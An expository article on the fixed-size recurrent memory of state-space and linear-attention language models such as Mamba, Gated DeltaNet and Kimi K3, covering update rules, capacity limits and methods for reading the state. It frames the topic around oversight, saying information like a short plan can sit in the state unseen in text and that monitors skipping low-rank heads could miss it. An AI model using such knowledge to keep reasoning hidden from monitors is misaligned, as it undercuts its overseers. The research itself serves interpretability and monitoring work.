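# Reading and monitoring the recurrent memory of state-space and linear-attention language models

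## The fixed-size memory and the tools for reading it

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each prediction depends on the tokens before it, so the model needs some memory of them. Most large language models are transformers, which keep a separate record of every token and use all the records to produce each new token. State-space models and linear-attention models instead keep a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. Each new token changes the numbers in this block, which is usually called the recurrent state.

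Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have begun to ask what such a block contains, partly for a practical reason. Much of the oversight of AI systems relies on what a model does and writes, including its written reasoning, but the recurrent state carries information from each token to the next without that information appearing in the text. A transformer's records do this too, but they keep each token's contribution separate, while a recurrent state adds the contributions together. The question now extends beyond small research models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that keeps a recurrent state in about three-quarters of its layers.

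### Keeping every token, or keeping a sum

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the layers revise one after another. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It stores the key and value in the key-value cache, after those of all earlier tokens. The layer then takes the dot product of the new query with every key in the cache, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer's output is the weighted average of the values. If the query matches one key much better than the rest, the output is close to that key's value. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

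Standard attention needs more computation and memory as the text grows. *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, gives a figure of about N²/2 dot products for a text of N tokens, plus a cache that gains an entry with every token. The 24 layers of K3 that use standard attention store their keys and values in compressed form, using multi-head latent attention (MLA). Together they take about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, or about 27 gigabytes for a million tokens. If all 93 layers kept such a cache, it would take about 105 gigabytes per GPU. The memory of the 69 recurrent layers totals about 54 megabytes, however long the text.

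That last figure follows from the model's dimensions. SemiAnalysis lists 96 heads of width 128 for each recurrent layer, and each head keeps a 128 × 128 matrix. That makes about 1.57 million numbers per layer and 108.5 million over the 69 layers. At four bytes each, split across eight GPUs, they take up 54 megabytes per GPU. After only 64 tokens, the cache of an uncompressed attention layer with the same heads would be as large as one layer's recurrent state.

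A cache also serves as a record of the past, since new entries don't change old ones. A recurrent state keeps no such record, because each token changes its numbers in place. This causes a problem when two requests begin with the same text. They can share a cache's entries for the common opening, but if they shared a recurrent state, whichever request continued first would overwrite the state the other still needs. Moonshot, writing as Kimi (2026), acknowledged this difficulty when it announced K3. SGLang handles it by saving read-only copies of the state at certain points and letting each request change a private copy. Similarly, anyone who wants to inspect the state at token 5,000 after the model has reached token 6,000 needs a saved copy or has to run the text again.

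### The general update

Recurrent layers of this kind share a template:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state

The template comes from control theory, where A describes how a system changes on its own, B how an outside input changes it, and C what an instrument would measure. The update is linear in the state because it uses the old state only by multiplying it by A. This linearity lets training software process many tokens at once.

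The designs differ mostly in what they allow A to be. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of simplifications. Mamba-1, by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token, so the token influences how much the layer keeps. The layer shrinks the old state by the factor exp(ΔA), where A is negative, and multiplies the input by Δ before adding it. The larger Δ is, the faster the layer forgets and the more heavily it weights the current token, and a Δ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. A is diagonal in Mamba-1, so each number in the state fades at its own rate without mixing with the others. Mamba-2 uses a single rate per head instead, which makes the layer somewhat less expressive but faster to train, because the computation suits hardware built for matrix multiplication.

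The forget gate, a factor usually written α and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks the old state. Its effects compound, so if α stays at 0.99, a write keeps 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and less than one part in 20,000 after 1,000.

Linear attention follows the same template but is derived from the transformer. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with q. The layer can therefore add up the key-value products first and apply the query afterwards. The update is S′ = S + kvᵀ and the output is S′ᵀq, where S is the old state, S′ is the new one, and kvᵀ is a table of the products of each number in the key (rows) with each number in the value (columns). The key corresponds to B, the value to the input, and the query to C, while A leaves the old state unchanged. Adding a forget gate α gives Mamba-2's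 rule, S′ = αS + kvᵀ.

### A worked example

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, nothing is forgotten, and the state starts empty. The model stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 5) under the key (0, 1). The state is now a table with (3, 1) in its first row and (2, 5) in its second. To answer a query, the model multiplies each row by the matching number in the query and adds the results. The query (1, 0) therefore returns (3, 1) and the query (0, 1) returns (2, 5), exactly the values that were stored.

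If we now write (0, 4) under (1, 0), a key already in use, plain addition adds it to the value already stored there. The first row becomes (3, 5), so the query (1, 0) returns a value that no token wrote. SGLang gives an equivalent example in text, where a document first says that a man is in Beijing and later says that he has moved to Shanghai. Querying the state for where he lives then returns a mixture of the two cities.

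The delta rule, the basis of the DeltaNet architecture, corrects this by first reading what the state currently returns for the key, here (3, 1), and subtracting it from the new value, which gives (−3, 3). Adding that difference to the first row makes the query (1, 0) return (0, 4) and leaves the second row unchanged. The layer also computes a write strength β for each token, which scales the correction. At β = 1 the new value fully replaces the old one, at β = 0 the state does not change, and at β = 0.5 the query would return (1.5, 2.5), halfway between the old and new values. The full rule is S′ = S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ.

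*Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) traces the delta rule back to work by Widrow and colleagues in 1960 and also interprets it as gradient descent. The rule is exactly one descent step, with learning rate β, on the error ½‖Sᵀk − v‖², which measures how far the state is from returning v when the query is k. In effect, the state is a tiny model that the layer trains as it processes the text.

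The delta rule does not remove interference between keys. After the overwrite, the table holds (0, 4) and (2, 5). The query (0.6, 0.8) has the same length as the two keys but points between them, so it returns 0.6 × (0, 4) + 0.8 × (2, 5) = (1.6, 6.4), which is again a value that was never stored. Writing under one key can also change what another key returns. If (1, 1) is stored under the key (0.6, 0.8) at full strength, that key returns (1, 1), but the query (1, 0) now returns (−0.36, 0.76) instead of (0, 4). Interference disappears only when the keys are at right angles. A head whose keys have 128 numbers can have at most 128 such directions, so some blending is unavoidable in a long text.

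### Combining forgetting with overwriting

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) puts most of the current rules into a single notation, which the table below follows. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, and Diag(α) is a matrix that multiplies each row of the state by its own factor.

| Layer | New state S′ | Forget gate | Removes the old value before writing |
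|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + kvᵀ | none | no |
| Mamba-1 | Γ ⊙ S + kvᵀ | one factor per entry | no |
| Mamba-2 | αS + kvᵀ | one factor per head | no |
| DeltaNet | (I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ | none | yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ | one factor per head | yes |
| Kimi Delta Attention | (I − βkkᵀ)Diag(α)S + βkvᵀ | one factor per row | yes |
| RWKV-7 | (Diag(α) − (a⊙κ)κᵀ)S + k̃vᵀ | one factor per row | yes, under a separate key κ |
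| Gated DeltaNet-2 | (I − k(b⊙k)ᵀ)Diag(α)S + k(w⊙v)ᵀ | one factor per row | yes, with separate gates for erasing and writing |

Gated DeltaNet combines a forget gate with the delta rule because the two fail in different situations. A forget gate weakens everything in the head at once, including information that is still useful. The delta rule edits one association at a time and has no quick way to clear out a finished topic. Yang and colleagues tested DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters by hiding an item in filler text and asking for it back. With a passkey in 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet scored 98.8 percent and Mamba-2 scored 30.4. With a number in 4,000 tokens of ordinary prose, which contains far more irrelevant material to clear, Mamba-2 scored 56.2 percent and DeltaNet scored 18.6. Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2 percent on the number test and 91.8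 on the passkey test, a little below DeltaNet on the latter, where forgetting can only hurt.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which gives each row of the state its own forget gate. In the worked example, a gate of (1, 0.5) would preserve whatever is stored under (1, 0) and halve whatever is stored under (0, 1). Real keys seldom line up with single rows, and fading one row weakens every association whose key has some weight there. If all the row factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows. K3 adds a floor to the gate so that, according to SGLang, every row keeps at least e⁻⁵ of its contents, or about 0.7 percent, at each step. The forget gate therefore cannot wipe a row with a single token. The engineers chose the floor for numerical reasons, but it also lets a trace of old material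 outlast a deliberate clearing. A second strong decay would reduce that trace to almost nothing.

In DeltaNet, one key decides both where the layer erases and where it writes. RWKV-7 relaxes this delta rule by using one vector, κ, for erasing and another, k̃, for writing, so a layer can remove one thing while storing something unrelated. A third vector, a, sets how strongly the erasure acts on each row. Gated DeltaNet-2, by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, also separates erasing from writing but keeps a single key. A gate b selects which parts of the key count when the layer looks up what to erase, and a gate w selects which parts of the new value go in. In their comparison at 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet-2 outperformed Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Mamba-3 overall, with its clearest gains when several keys competed for retrieval. Mamba-3 adds rotations of the state, which help with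 tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, and a contribution from the previous token, but it never subtracts an old value.

Whether a layer subtracts matters for interpreting it. In Mamba-2, what a token adds to a layer's state depends only on the key and value the layer computes for that token, but in the delta family it also depends on what the state already contains. Storing the same value under the same key may therefore change the state a lot at one point in a text and not at all at another, where the state already returns that value for that key. In the worked example, storing (0, 4) under (1, 0) a second time would have added zero.

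### Which models carry a recurrent state

The large open models that use recurrent layers are hybrids that also use standard attention. Kimi's model card for K3 lists 69 recurrent layers (KDA) and 24 full-attention layers (MLA). In the configuration file that SemiAnalysis cites, every fourth layer and the final layer use full attention, so most of the stack repeats three recurrent layers followed by one that can look up any earlier token directly.

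K3.1 Pro came out in the autumn of 2026. Kimi describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot released the weights on November 4, kept all 69 KDA layers and changed the other 24 to sparse attention. In those 24 layers, a learned index picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. In a text of several hundred thousand tokens, only the recurrent layers therefore sum over everything so far. Raschka also finds KDA in GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

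Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 are hybrids too. The Qwen line uses Gated DeltaNet for its recurrent layers, and the Nemotron line uses Mamba-2. Developers are turning to hybrids because they need less memory and generate text faster. Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, and compared it with a model that used MLA throughout and was trained with the same recipe. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, needed up to 75 percent less cache, and generated text up to six times faster at a context of a million tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models carry a recurrent state.

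Hybrid models make the evidence harder to interpret. A pure Mamba model keeps almost all its information about earlier inputs in its recurrent state, with a short buffer holding the last few. In K3, a fact that has faded from the recurrent layers may still be intact in the cache of an attention layer just above them. Much of the research on what recurrent states contain used small pure models, so its results may not transfer to hybrids like K3.

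### Three objects called "hidden state"

"Hidden state" refers to different objects in the literature, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge what an experiment measured. Lahoti and colleagues use it for the recurrent state. In SGLang's walkthrough, it means the vector of 7,168 numbers passed from layer to layer at a single token position, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Elsewhere it can mean a layer's output.

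K3's dimensions help to distinguish the recurrent state, a layer's output and the residual stream. One layer's recurrent state is a single set of 96 matrices, each 128 × 128, for the whole text so far. At each token, 96 queries retrieve a total of 12,288 numbers from those matrices. The layer filters these numbers through a gate and converts them to a vector of 7,168 numbers, which is its output for that token. In an ordinary model, the residual stream at a token position is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far.

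In the worked example after the overwrite, the state has (0, 4) in its first row and (2, 5) in its second. If the current token's query is (1, 0), the output is (0, 4). The value (2, 5) is in the state but doesn't contribute to this output or anything downstream of it, so measuring the layer's output at that token would not detect it. Without forgetting, a query of (0, 1) a hundred tokens later would retrieve it intact. An experiment on layer outputs or the residual stream therefore shows what the model has just retrieved but can miss what it has stored and not yet used.

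K3 also departs from the standard residual stream. It groups its layers into blocks of twelve (the last has nine) and saves a summary of each block. Each layer's input is a learned mixture of the token's starting vector, the summaries of earlier blocks and the partial sum of its own block. Methods that assume a single running total will need some adjustment to work on K3.

### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. To test whether a recurrent state records which city a text is about, a researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the state at the end of each, labels it with the city, and trains the probe to predict the label from the state. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on texts it has not seen. High accuracy means that a simple function can extract the information from the state, but it does not show that the model uses that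 information. A probe with enough capacity may also learn to work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the state.

A lens is a map from internal activity to words in the model's vocabulary. The simplest, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream partway up the model by the matrix that normally converts the final layer's vector into a score for every word. The top-scoring words roughly indicate the model's prediction at that depth. This works fairly well because the layers all add to one vector in shared coordinates. A recurrent state is a matrix of key rows and value columns with no such link to the vocabulary, so a lens for it has to account for how the state's contents reach the output.

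A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to decompose a vector of activity without using labels. It encodes the vector as a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds it as a sum of learned components, called atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many atoms at once. To interpret an atom, researchers collect the passages where its coefficient is largest and look for what they have in common. They usually hope that each atom will correspond to one recognisable feature, such as French text or the name of a city, but training doesn't guarantee this. In a recurrent model, a single token's write is a more natural unit to decompose than the whole state, which mixes the traces of thousands of tokens.

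Activation patching tests whether a model's internal activity affects its output. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a man lives in Beijing or Shanghai, and saves the internal activity from the Shanghai run. The researcher then reruns the Beijing text, swaps in the saved activity at one place, for example the recurrent state of a single layer, and asks where the man lives. If the answer changes to Shanghai, that state carried information that the model used. An unchanged answer is less conclusive, because a hybrid model may have taken the city from an attention layer's cache. A patch can also combine activity that would never occur together in an ordinary run, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works.

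## How much a fixed-size state can hold

A recurrent state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. If a purely recurrent model could have read any of more than 2ᵇ texts, at least two of them must leave it in the same state, and it will continue both in the same way from then on. Neither better training nor a better method of reading the state can get around this limit, because the model retains nothing that distinguishes the two texts.

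*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) uses this count to prove a theorem about copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, then has to repeat it after a marker. The model's weights are the same for every string, so its state at the marker determines its output. A model with a b-bit state can therefore copy at most 2ᵇ strings. There are Dᴸ equally likely strings, so its success rate is at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ. For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 values, enough to distinguish all 676 two-letter strings. But there are 17,576 three-letter strings, and the model can copy at most 6 percent of them correctly. Once the string needs more bits than the state has, each additional bit halves the maximum success rate.

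The theorem counts only the memory that depends on the input, so it holds however large the weights are. It doesn't limit transformers, because their cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and producing the token that came next. The width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Its cache grows in proportion to the length, which, counted the same way, is close to the least memory any copying model could use. The theorem doesn't limit hybrids like K3 either, because the cache in their attention layers also grows with the text.

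They also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while the transformers' declined gradually. The counting bound doesn't explain these failures. Three hundred random letters carry about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 89 numbers of 16 bits each, and Mamba's state had room for that.

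### From bits to recall in a single head

Each of K3's recurrent heads holds a 128 × 128 matrix. At 16 bits per number, that is 262,144 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17.2 bits, so one head can hold at most about 15,000 random tokens. K3 has 96 of these heads in each of its 69 recurrent layers, so together they can hold at most about 100 million.

Ordinary text is more predictable than random tokens, which raises the ceiling further. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) measured an average loss of 2.29 for a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles. That is about 3.3 bits per token, so a code based on the model's predictions could fit roughly 79,000 tokens of this text into the bits of one head. This ceiling is too high to reassure anyone worried about what a state might conceal, since 50 random tokens, about the length of a short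 plan, would take up only a third of one percent of one head.

The amount a layer can read back exactly is much smaller. A head has room for only 128 keys at right angles to each other, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that storing more associations than that must cause some retrieval error.

The gap between 15,000 tokens and 128 keys exists mostly because the two figures count items of different sizes. A value is a vector of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, or 2,048 bits, so 128 values take 262,144 bits and fill the head completely. The same 2,048 bits could identify 119 tokens, but the layer uses them all to store one value, even if a later layer only needs the identity of the token the value came from.

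The two limits are largely independent, as changing the precision shows. Wan and colleagues keep their states at 32 bits per number, which doubles the ceiling in bits relative to 16-bit storage but adds no orthogonal keys. The bits are also not all equally useful. *LeapQuant* (2026), a method for storing the state in fewer bits, measures how far the compressed state drifts from a 32-bit reference. Under the delta rule, each write depends on what the state already returns, so a rounding error at one token also affects later writes.

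A layer can store more than 128 associations if it only has to identify the right value, not reproduce it. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated how many in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. They take n random keys and n random values, each a vector of d numbers, and look for a d × d matrix that links them. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives a vector, and recall succeeds if that vector has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other. They proved that for large d, a suitable matrix exists if d² is greater than 2n ln n, and none exists if d² is smaller.

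The logarithm arises because the correct value must outscore every wrong value, including the one with the most noise. If the vectors are scaled so that the correct value scores about 1, the other stored pairs add random noise of size √n/d to each wrong value's score. The largest of n such noise terms is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, so the correct value scores highest only if √(2n ln n)/d is below 1, or equivalently if 2n ln n is below d².

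For d = 128, the formula gives about 1,160 associations. That figure applies to the best possible matrix, chosen with all the pairs known in advance. A recurrent layer has to write the pairs one at a time, and the plain sum used by basic linear attention is guaranteed to work only up to about 350 pairs. Well beyond that point, the sum still works for most pairs but fails for a few. Barnfield and colleagues reach the higher threshold by reserving a small part of the matrix to correct those failures.

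*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reaches the same threshold with methods from statistical physics and compares the two kinds of matrix. With a plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, so some fall below competing scores. The best matrix keeps each correct score just above the highest score its competitors are likely to reach. The paper also finds that trained matrices of realistic size store more than the formula predicts, because the formula becomes accurate only very slowly as d grows. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise the figure for d = 128 to about 1,800.

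Identifying one value out of 1,160 takes about 10 bits, so 1,160 associations carry about 12,000 bits. With the correction, the total is about 20,000 bits. Either way, a head that answers one linear query at a time, with random keys, reliably returns well under a tenth of its 262,144 bits. The state may provide more usable information if later layers can narrow down a list of candidates, because the matrix then only has to rank the correct value near the top. By Barnfield and colleagues' formula for this looser test, a 128 × 128 matrix could store about 4,000 associations and rank nearly every correct value in the top tenth. A researcher who has the whole matrix can also apply any function to it, including ones the model never computes, and may recover information that the model cannot.

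### A hash table inside Mamba

These thresholds concern matrices that mathematicians construct or optimise directly. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied how a trained recurrent layer handles a similar problem. In their task, multi-query associative recall, the model reads a list of random key-value pairs such as A 6, B 3, C 7. Some keys then reappear among filler tokens, and after each one the model has to produce the matching value, such as 3 after B. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model cannot learn them during training and has to carry them in its state.

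The paper first reduces Mamba to a single layer without gates, forgetting or nonlinear functions, which leaves linear attention preceded by a short convolution that combines neighbouring tokens. It then works out by hand how such a layer could solve the task. The convolution places each token next to the one before it, so when the layer reads 3 it also has B available. The layer writes 3 into the state under the key B, and B serves as the query when it appears again.

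This works perfectly with one dimension for each word in the vocabulary, because all the keys are then at right angles. The state is a table with a column for every possible key, a row for every possible value, and a 1 for each key-value pair in the prompt. For a vocabulary of 50,000, though, the table would have 2.5 billion entries. The practical version compresses keys and values into far fewer dimensions. It relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that V vectors fit into a number of dimensions proportional to ln V with only small errors in their dot products. Koren and colleagues compare the result to a hash table, a data structure that stores items under short codes computed from their names.

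Every stored pair other than the right one adds a small error to the answer. In the worst case all these errors point the same way, but usually they partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of pairs. This leads to a formula for the probability of correct recall:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size, D is the width of the token embeddings, and N is the number of state entries per channel. The part of the state that holds the values has size N × D. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The constant a is 1 for a single query and about 5/4 for several. To keep recall reliable, N × D has to grow in proportion to F × ln V. Doubling the number of pairs therefore takes about twice the state, and so does squaring the vocabulary size. The paper also proves, by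 counting bits, that any fixed-size state must grow at least this fast, whatever its architecture.

If the formula held for N = D = 128 and a vocabulary of 150,000, single-query recall would be 99 percent reliable with about 190 pairs and 50 percent reliable with about 560. These figures are in the same range as the 350 for a plain sum because in both cases the correct answer's score has to exceed the largest of many noise terms.

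Koren and colleagues checked the formula by training models with many combinations of N and D. With 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 1,024, accuracy was close to the predicted curve. A full Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions restored, followed a curve of the same shape, with the constant a roughly halved to fit the results. They kept the best of several training runs for each setting, so the curves show what a layer can learn rather than what it usually learns. In tests with vocabularies of up to 50,000 words and contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, recall fell faster with vocabulary size than the formula predicts, so the estimates for a 128 × 128 head are somewhat optimistic.

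The most useful result for interpretability is that the trained state can be read. The raw state looked like random numbers, but multiplying it on one side by the matrix that turns a token into a query, and on the other by the matrix that turns the layer's output into a score for each word, produced a table of keys against values that closely matched the pairs in the prompt. In effect, the table shows how the layer would respond to every possible query, so it includes pairs that the model has stored but not yet used. The method needs only the model's own weights, not a trained probe.

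Other tests supported the proposed mechanism. Many sets of weights can implement the same computation, so Koren and colleagues examined products of weight matrices that are the same for all of these sets. In the trained linear model, these products compared the current token with the earlier keys and returned the token that followed the match, as the hand-built design does. Recall failed completely when the researchers removed the convolution.

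Reading the state of a large language model this way would be much harder. A researcher can list every possible query in the one-layer model because each query depends on a single token, but in a deep model a query depends on the residual stream, which already contains information from the surrounding text, so no such list exists. The layer's output also passes through many more layers before it affects the predicted word. The study tested its largest models, pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, only on recall, using lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the largest model did best, though the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size. The falling accuracy is consistent with a capacity limit, but it could also occur because a model fails to retrieve something its state still holds.

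### How much of the state trained models use

Researchers have also measured how much of the available space a state occupies on ordinary text, usually starting from its singular values. The state is a matrix, and any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one key direction to one value direction. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns, and the rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. Each token raises the rank by at most one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that a 128 × 128 state cannot reach full rank until the model has processed 128 tokens.

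In real data almost every singular value is at least slightly above zero, so researchers use an "effective rank" that discounts the weak ones. Unfortunately, they define it in different ways:

- Sun and colleagues count the singular values larger than one ten-thousandth of the largest.
- Wan and colleagues count how many of the largest are needed to make up 95 percent of the sum of squares, which they call the energy.
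- Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, divide the sum of squares by the square of the largest.

Suppose a 128 × 128 state has one singular value of 10 and 127 singular values of 1. Its effective rank is 128 by the first definition, 117 by the second and about 2.3 by the third. A claim that recurrent states are "low-rank" therefore means little without the definition used. None of the three definitions depends on what the patterns represent, so two states with identical singular values could hold completely different information.

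Wan and colleagues examined all 192 heads of their Gated DeltaNet, each with a 256 × 256 state. On both natural text and a retrieval task, most heads had an effective rank far below 256 by the 95 percent definition, and the rank varied widely between heads. Nazari and Rusch found a similarly uneven spread of singular values in a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters.

If much of the state is redundant, a model should perform about as well with a smaller one. Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key and query dimensions from a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, which halved the state, and then briefly trained the model further. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) improved from 16.8 to 16.3, and its average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell only from 59.4 to 58.0 percent. Their method chose which dimensions to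 keep by analysing the keys and queries, but removing a random half worked almost as well, with a perplexity of 16.9 and an accuracy of 57.8 percent. The experiment shows that half the state is enough for these tasks, but the removed half may still have held information, because the extra training let the model adjust to losing it.

Recall declined much more. When the researchers hid a fact in 4,000 tokens of text and asked the model for it, its score fell from 81.3 to 61.9 percent. When they made the same cut to the recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 9B, a hybrid, its score stayed at 100 percent, probably because its attention layers can look the fact up directly. If so, testing a hybrid's recall is not a good way to find out what its recurrent state contains.

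Wan and colleagues shrank the state without further training. Their method, SPARE, restricts each head's keys to a few fixed directions and gives more directions to heads whose singular values are more spread out. It reduced the state from 48 megabytes to 12 or 6.

| State size | Average loss on Wikipedia text | Four-choice retrieval | Average of three question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
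| 48 MB (original) | 2.29 | 70.5% | 41.0% |
| 12 MB | 2.53 | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| 6 MB | 2.82 | 56.8% | 26.4% |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the retrieval test, so with an eighth of its state the model kept about 70 percent of its advantage over chance. But its loss rose from 2.29 to 2.82, a 69 percent increase in perplexity. The states may be redundant, but the parts that SPARE discarded still helped the model predict text.

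Linear memory theory helps explain why a modest loss of rank can do so little harm. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated how many associations a matrix of limited rank can store. At half the full rank, the best matrix keeps about 92 percent of full-rank capacity, and at a quarter it keeps about 62 percent. A head can therefore have a fairly low rank and still hold many associations.

Sun and colleagues found evidence that the low-rank heads may even be the more important ones. In Qwen3-Next, a hybrid model from Alibaba, the recurrent heads divide into two groups of about equal size, one with high effective rank and one with low. Heads hardly ever switched groups within a text or between prose, code and mathematics, which suggests that training fixes each head's group. The researchers then removed one group at a time from the instruction-tuned version of the model. Removing high-rank heads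 lowered the score on a hidden-fact test from 93.8 to 90.6 percent, while removing low-rank heads lowered it to 46.9 percent. On a set of mathematics problems, the score fell from 75.0 to 68.8 percent without the high-rank heads and to 25.0 percent without the low-rank ones.

They suggest that the high-rank heads store every token indiscriminately and fill up with noise, while the low-rank heads keep a cleaner record of selected information. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. It also appears to be small, since every reported score is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests 32 questions per test. The drop from 93.8 to 90.6 percent would then be a single question. In the version of the model trained to reason at length, removing the high-rank heads also lowered the hidden-fact score substantially, from 90.6 to 62.5 percent. The large losses from removing low-rank heads are harder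 to dismiss, and they appeared in both versions. A monitor that ignored heads with low effective rank because little seemed to be happening in them could miss much of what the model relies on.

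## What the state keeps and loses in ordinary text

The size of a recurrent state limits how much of a text it can hold but does not determine which parts it keeps. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) studied which parts survive by trying to reconstruct ordinary text from Mamba's state after it read the text. They treated the words they could not recover as forgotten by the model.

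### Rebuilding text from the state

An auto-encoder consists of an encoder network that turns an input into another form and a decoder network that turns it back. In this study, the encoder is a pretrained Mamba model with fixed weights. After the encoder processes a text, the decoder receives its final state from every layer, along with the short convolution buffer that holds the last few inputs. The decoder, initially a copy of the same Mamba model, starts from the saved state and generates a text one token at a time. Training adjusts the decoder's weights to bring that text closer to the original.

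The researchers used Mamba models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and texts of 4 to 256 tokens, and trained a separate decoder for each length. The training text came from the Pile, the collection used to pretrain Mamba, minus its copyrighted parts. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100, and with the omission rate, which is the percentage drop in a token's count from the originals to the reconstructions. A token that occurs ten times in the originals and six times in the reconstructions has an omission rate of 40 percent.

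With the smallest model, the F1 score was 98.6 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. Larger models did better on long texts, although the 790-million-parameter model beat the 1.4-billion one at two of the lengths. The kind of text also mattered a great deal. At 256 tokens, the smallest model's scores were:

| Text | F1 |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 69.7 |
| Tweets in Standard American English | 65.3 |
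| Tweets in African American Vernacular English | 59.7 |
| Mathematics problems | 41.6 |
| Randomly chosen number tokens | 0.5 |

In newspaper text, the models omitted numbers most often. The smallest model omitted 50.8 percent of them and the largest 22.7 percent. Among names, they omitted organisations most often, at 35.8 percent for the smallest model and 12.3 percent for the largest. They omitted determiners such as "the" less often than any other part of speech. When a model got a number wrong, it usually got most of the digits wrong, as when it changed "42" to "57".

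Hossain and colleagues suspected that Mamba forgets what it rarely saw in training, so they counted words in a 178-million-token sample of the Pile. Each distinct number occurred 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner about 16,000 times. Texts that the model predicted less accurately also lost more tokens. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because punctuation had one of the largest model's highest omission rates after numbers, even though each distinct punctuation mark occurred 584 times on average, compared with 30 for each noun. The words this model omitted most often included "What" and "Suppose", which are common in English and especially in mathematics problems.

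A shortage of bits cannot explain these losses either. Storing 256 random tokens takes only about 4,400 bits, even with a vocabulary of 150,000. Those bits would fit into 275 numbers of 16 bits each, and the smallest model's state has about 590,000 numbers.

### Failures of the decoder

A failed reconstruction shows that the state has lost information only if the decoder would have recovered that information had it been there. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that their method reproduces earlier findings, such as that reconstruction gets worse with longer texts and better with larger models. However, a weak decoder would produce both patterns even if the state had lost nothing. Longer texts are harder to write out, and the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder, so larger models also have larger decoders. A fairer test would keep the encoder fixed and enlarge only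 the decoder.

The decoder failed in one of their experiments, which gave Mamba a single token repeated between 4 and 256 times. The reconstruction contained the right token more than 90 percent of the time, but at every length above 4 the decoder typically kept repeating it until it hit the 300-token limit. Each decoder had trained on texts of only one length, so during training it could stop at the right point without reading a count from the state. The near-zero score on random numbers may also reflect a failure of the decoder, since a decoder trained on ordinary text had no practice with long strings of unrelated numbers.

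A word can also appear in the reconstruction without having been kept in the state. The decoder is a language model, so it can often predict where "the" belongs, and a "the" in the wrong place still counts as retained in the omission rate. Running the decoder from the state of an unrelated text would show how much it can predict without the right state. Numbers are much harder to predict, so the largest model's omission rate of 22.7 percent for numbers is fairly good evidence that its state kept most of the numbers in a 256-token passage.

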